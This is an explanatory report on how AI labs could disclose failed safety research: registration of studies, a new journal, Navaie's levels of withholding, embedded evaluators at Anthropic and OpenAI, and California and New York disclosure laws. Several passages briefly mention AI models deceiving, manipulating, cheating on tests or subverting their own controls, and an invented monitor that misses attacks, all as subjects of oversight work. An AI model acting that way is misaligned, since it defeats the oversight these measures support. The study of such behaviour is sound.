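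Scher listed many drawbacks of registration and ended up opposing it. A failed experiment provides almost no evidence if the researchers weren't competent, so someone would have to check the quality of each project, and the people best able to do this may have better uses for their time. Registration might also lead researchers to copy one another's topics, although it could equally stop them from all trying the same bad idea first. Scher thought simpler measures might bring some of the benefit, such as small grants for writing up negative results, or respected researchers arguing publicly for their publication. Grants would help students and independent researchers most, since staff at frontier labs are more likely to lack time or permission than money.

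For industry, the most serious drawback on Scher's list is that some safety work is private and would never enter the database. A lab could reduce this problem by registering sealed plans. For each plan, it would publish a hash, a short code calculated from the document that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Outsiders could then count how many plans the lab had registered and how many it had later opened. The lab could still leave its riskiest projects unregistered, so the count's reliability would depend on the rule about what to register.

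The pace of the work is another obstacle. Karl and colleagues report that pre-registration has not caught on in machine learning, and they suspect that one reason is that researchers often need to change course. Registration suits a decisive test of an established method much better than a week of exploratory work. It is also much easier for AI agents than for people. The frozen papers from Anthropic's August 2026 study already amount to a private register, so the company would only have to publish them.

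### A journal that wants negative results

The editors of the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal for research on aligning AI, including AI far more capable than people, want more negative results. Their examples are impossibility theorems, refutations of published findings, and failed attempts to formalise an idea where the authors can explain the failure. In the second half of 2026 the journal was inviting submissions of selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

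Most of the failures that labs have published would have trouble getting into the journal. A submission has to make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors decline, without review, papers on "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance" and interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. OpenAI's midtraining study and Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders would both probably need a more general argument. The journal welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier models, so a demonstration that a model misbehaves may be easier to publish there than a report that a remedy failed.

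Before the journal's launch, one of its organisers doubted that publication bias was a serious problem for the foundational topics it would cover, and thought it less of a danger there than in experimental psychology or economics. This is largely right for theorems, because a valid proof remains valid however many failed attempts came before it. The argument doesn't extend to experiments on safety methods, where a good benchmark score means less if it was the best of fifty. The organisers also had no plans to accept replications of empirical work at first, because they wanted to begin with a narrow, theoretical scope.

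The organisers' stronger point was that if one journal requires pre-registration and others don't, authors with an unregistered experiment can submit elsewhere. The Alignment Journal also requires every submission to be publicly available as a preprint, so it can't publish a paper that a company has blocked from release. It may do more about failures that authors play down, because its criteria require serious caveats to appear prominently, for instance in the abstract. A reviewer could use this rule against authors who put three failed variants in an appendix.

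### Rules for withholding

Labs sometimes have good reasons to keep a result private, and a code of practice could require them to state those reasons. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. The last column shows how each would apply to an invented case, a monitor that misses certain attacks.

| Level | What the researchers release | The faulty monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, tests and overall results | Everything, once the lab has replaced the monitor |
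| Public with redactions | The same, without the dangerous details | How often it misses attacks, but not which ones |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The successful attacks, shared with an outside testing team |
| Delayed release | A notice now and the material later | A notice that a result exists, with a condition for releasing it |

Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Even a company worried about its competitors could manage the second level for most failed methods.

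A committee would have to approve any restriction made on safety grounds. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who hadn't worked on the study and at least one outside expert, though a lab could sometimes use its own safety team in place of the outsider. The members would have to describe who might misuse the material and how, estimate the harm and consider whether redaction would be enough. They would then choose a disclosure level, set a date or condition for reviewing the decision and sign a public log entry identifying the kind of material withheld. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the members hearing the appeal would be new.

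A company that followed this procedure would find it hard to block a result just because it was embarrassing, since the form doesn't include embarrassment as a reason. A manager would have to invent a threat and persuade named people to sign the form. The procedure would do much less for results that nobody writes up. Navaie's requirements increase with the importance of a claim. Exploratory work has only light duties, while researchers who use a result to steer other people's research must report null results too. A team that abandons a method without saying so makes no claim about it, so the team could follow the code without mentioning the failure.

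Navaie acknowledges that the first lab to adopt the code would take on burdens that its competitors avoided, and suggests three remedies. Conferences and journals could make compliance a condition of acceptance, funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims, and regulators could write similar requirements into their own codes and purchasing rules. Conferences have little influence over labs that publish on their own websites. The grants look more promising because they don't require a lab's cooperation. If a lab has privately seen a well-known method fail, an outside team with enough money and a suitable open model may find the same failure and publish it.

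### Outsiders inside the labs

Embedded assessors could in principle find failures that a company has never written up or has decided to keep private. Their contracts determine what they may look at and what they may publish.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

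METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic used its power to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

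The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic would not give it to the committee, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A company could withhold a list of failed methods for the same reason, since the list would save rivals time.

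OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

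Two of the assessors have described what they will study:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. This includes checking whether training encourages such behaviour and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. OpenAI has agreed that the team may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
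- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and cheating, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

These projects cover the models, tests and safeguards that OpenAI uses now, and METR's published assessments of Anthropic are also about risk. None of the announced plans includes reviewing abandoned research. The assessors could still report some important failures. For example, Transluce might find that one of OpenAI's tests regularly missed deception. That would be a failure of a method in current use, which is the kind of failure that labs have published least. But a training technique that OpenAI tried in 2025 and dropped would stay unreported unless it was relevant to one of the assessors' questions.

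### Disclosure laws and sharing between companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a company to list the safety methods it has tried. A company has to disclose a failed method only if the method affects one of the required documents or contributes to an incident.

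SB 53 may indirectly cover some failures, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. A developer that described a monitor as reliable after its own tests had shown it was unreliable could be breaking the law, but it could lawfully stop mentioning the monitor. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. That protection may matter more since OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, but a lie detector's poor performance would rarely count as such a danger.

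SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. This is close to the public log that Navaie wants. Other rules also don't require companies to report failed research. Navaie compares the proposed code with the US government's AI risk framework, an international management standard and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and treats compulsory reporting of null results as an addition to all three.

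Companies could also tell one another about failures without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement would cover a way around a safeguard that several companies use, but probably not a training method that merely did no good. Such sharing could stop one lab from relying on a safeguard that another had seen fail, and companies may be franker in private. But universities, officials and smaller developers would be left with the same distorted record.

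### What compulsory registration did for medicine

Evidence from medicine suggests that requiring researchers to register trials can make null results more likely to be reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later. Kaplan and Irvin thought registration was a likely explanation, because it makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the data. A comparison of two periods can't prove this, since ordinary care for heart patients also improved and left new treatments less room to help.

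Most US clinical trials in the 2020 study still missed the required deadline for posting results, which was usually a year, and only about 64% had reported by the time of the check. The government could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day but never had. Companies may have had a better record than universities because they had staff for the paperwork and expected to deal with the same regulator again.

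Registration didn't stop selective reporting within papers either. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and added about five other outcomes without saying so. Readers of an alignment paper usually have no public plan to check it against.

A similar mandate for AI would need to define clearly what counts as a study. A drug trial is easy to identify because it involves patients, ethics approval and months of preparation, but an alignment experiment may take half an hour. The US reporting law exempts the earliest stage of drug testing, and a law on AI would similarly have to exempt most exploratory work, or labs would face too much paperwork.

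One workable rule would require a company that cites a safeguard as a reason its model is safe to release to disclose every completed test of that safeguard, including the ones it failed. This would address blocked reports and omitted results where they could do the most harm. The rule would not cover methods the company had abandoned. It might also lead companies to run fewer tests, which a regulator could counter by setting a minimum amount of testing.

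### Could more reporting do harm?

If labs published every failure, careless experiments might bury the useful ones. Scher's worry about competence is sound, but weak evidence should do little harm to readers who recognise it. In the earlier lie-detector example, a negative result from a good test lowered the chance that the method worked from 20% to about 6%. Suppose a sloppy test comes out negative 70% of the time when the detector works and 80% when it doesn't. A negative result would lower the chance only to about 18%. Readers may mistake a sloppy test for a good one, so a short report needs to state how large an improvement the experiment could have detected and how hard the team tried to make the method work. The number of reports is becoming less of a problem because AI systems can search thousands of short ones, a use Scher also had in mind.

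Scher argued that if a register covers the whole field except for hazardous projects, a newcomer could use the gaps to work out where to look. Even a team's failure to publish a registered study could be a clue. But Scher conceded that this argument is too broad, because it would count against any clear map of the field. A lab can also make the gaps less revealing by reporting yearly totals for broad categories instead of listing each restricted project.

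Reporting rules might also make researchers avoid difficult questions. Karl and colleagues think the present system already does this, because people who need regular publications get so little credit for failures that they choose projects unlikely to fail. If a well-documented failure counted towards a promotion, they could take more risks. They could take fewer if journalists, courts or regulators treated a high failure rate as a sign of incompetence. A lab that tries 50 speculative ideas and reports 45 failures may be doing better research than one that makes five safe improvements and reports five successes, but its failure rate would look worse. Regulators could reduce this pressure by penalising companies for concealing failed tests of safeguards they rely on, rather than for the failures themselves.
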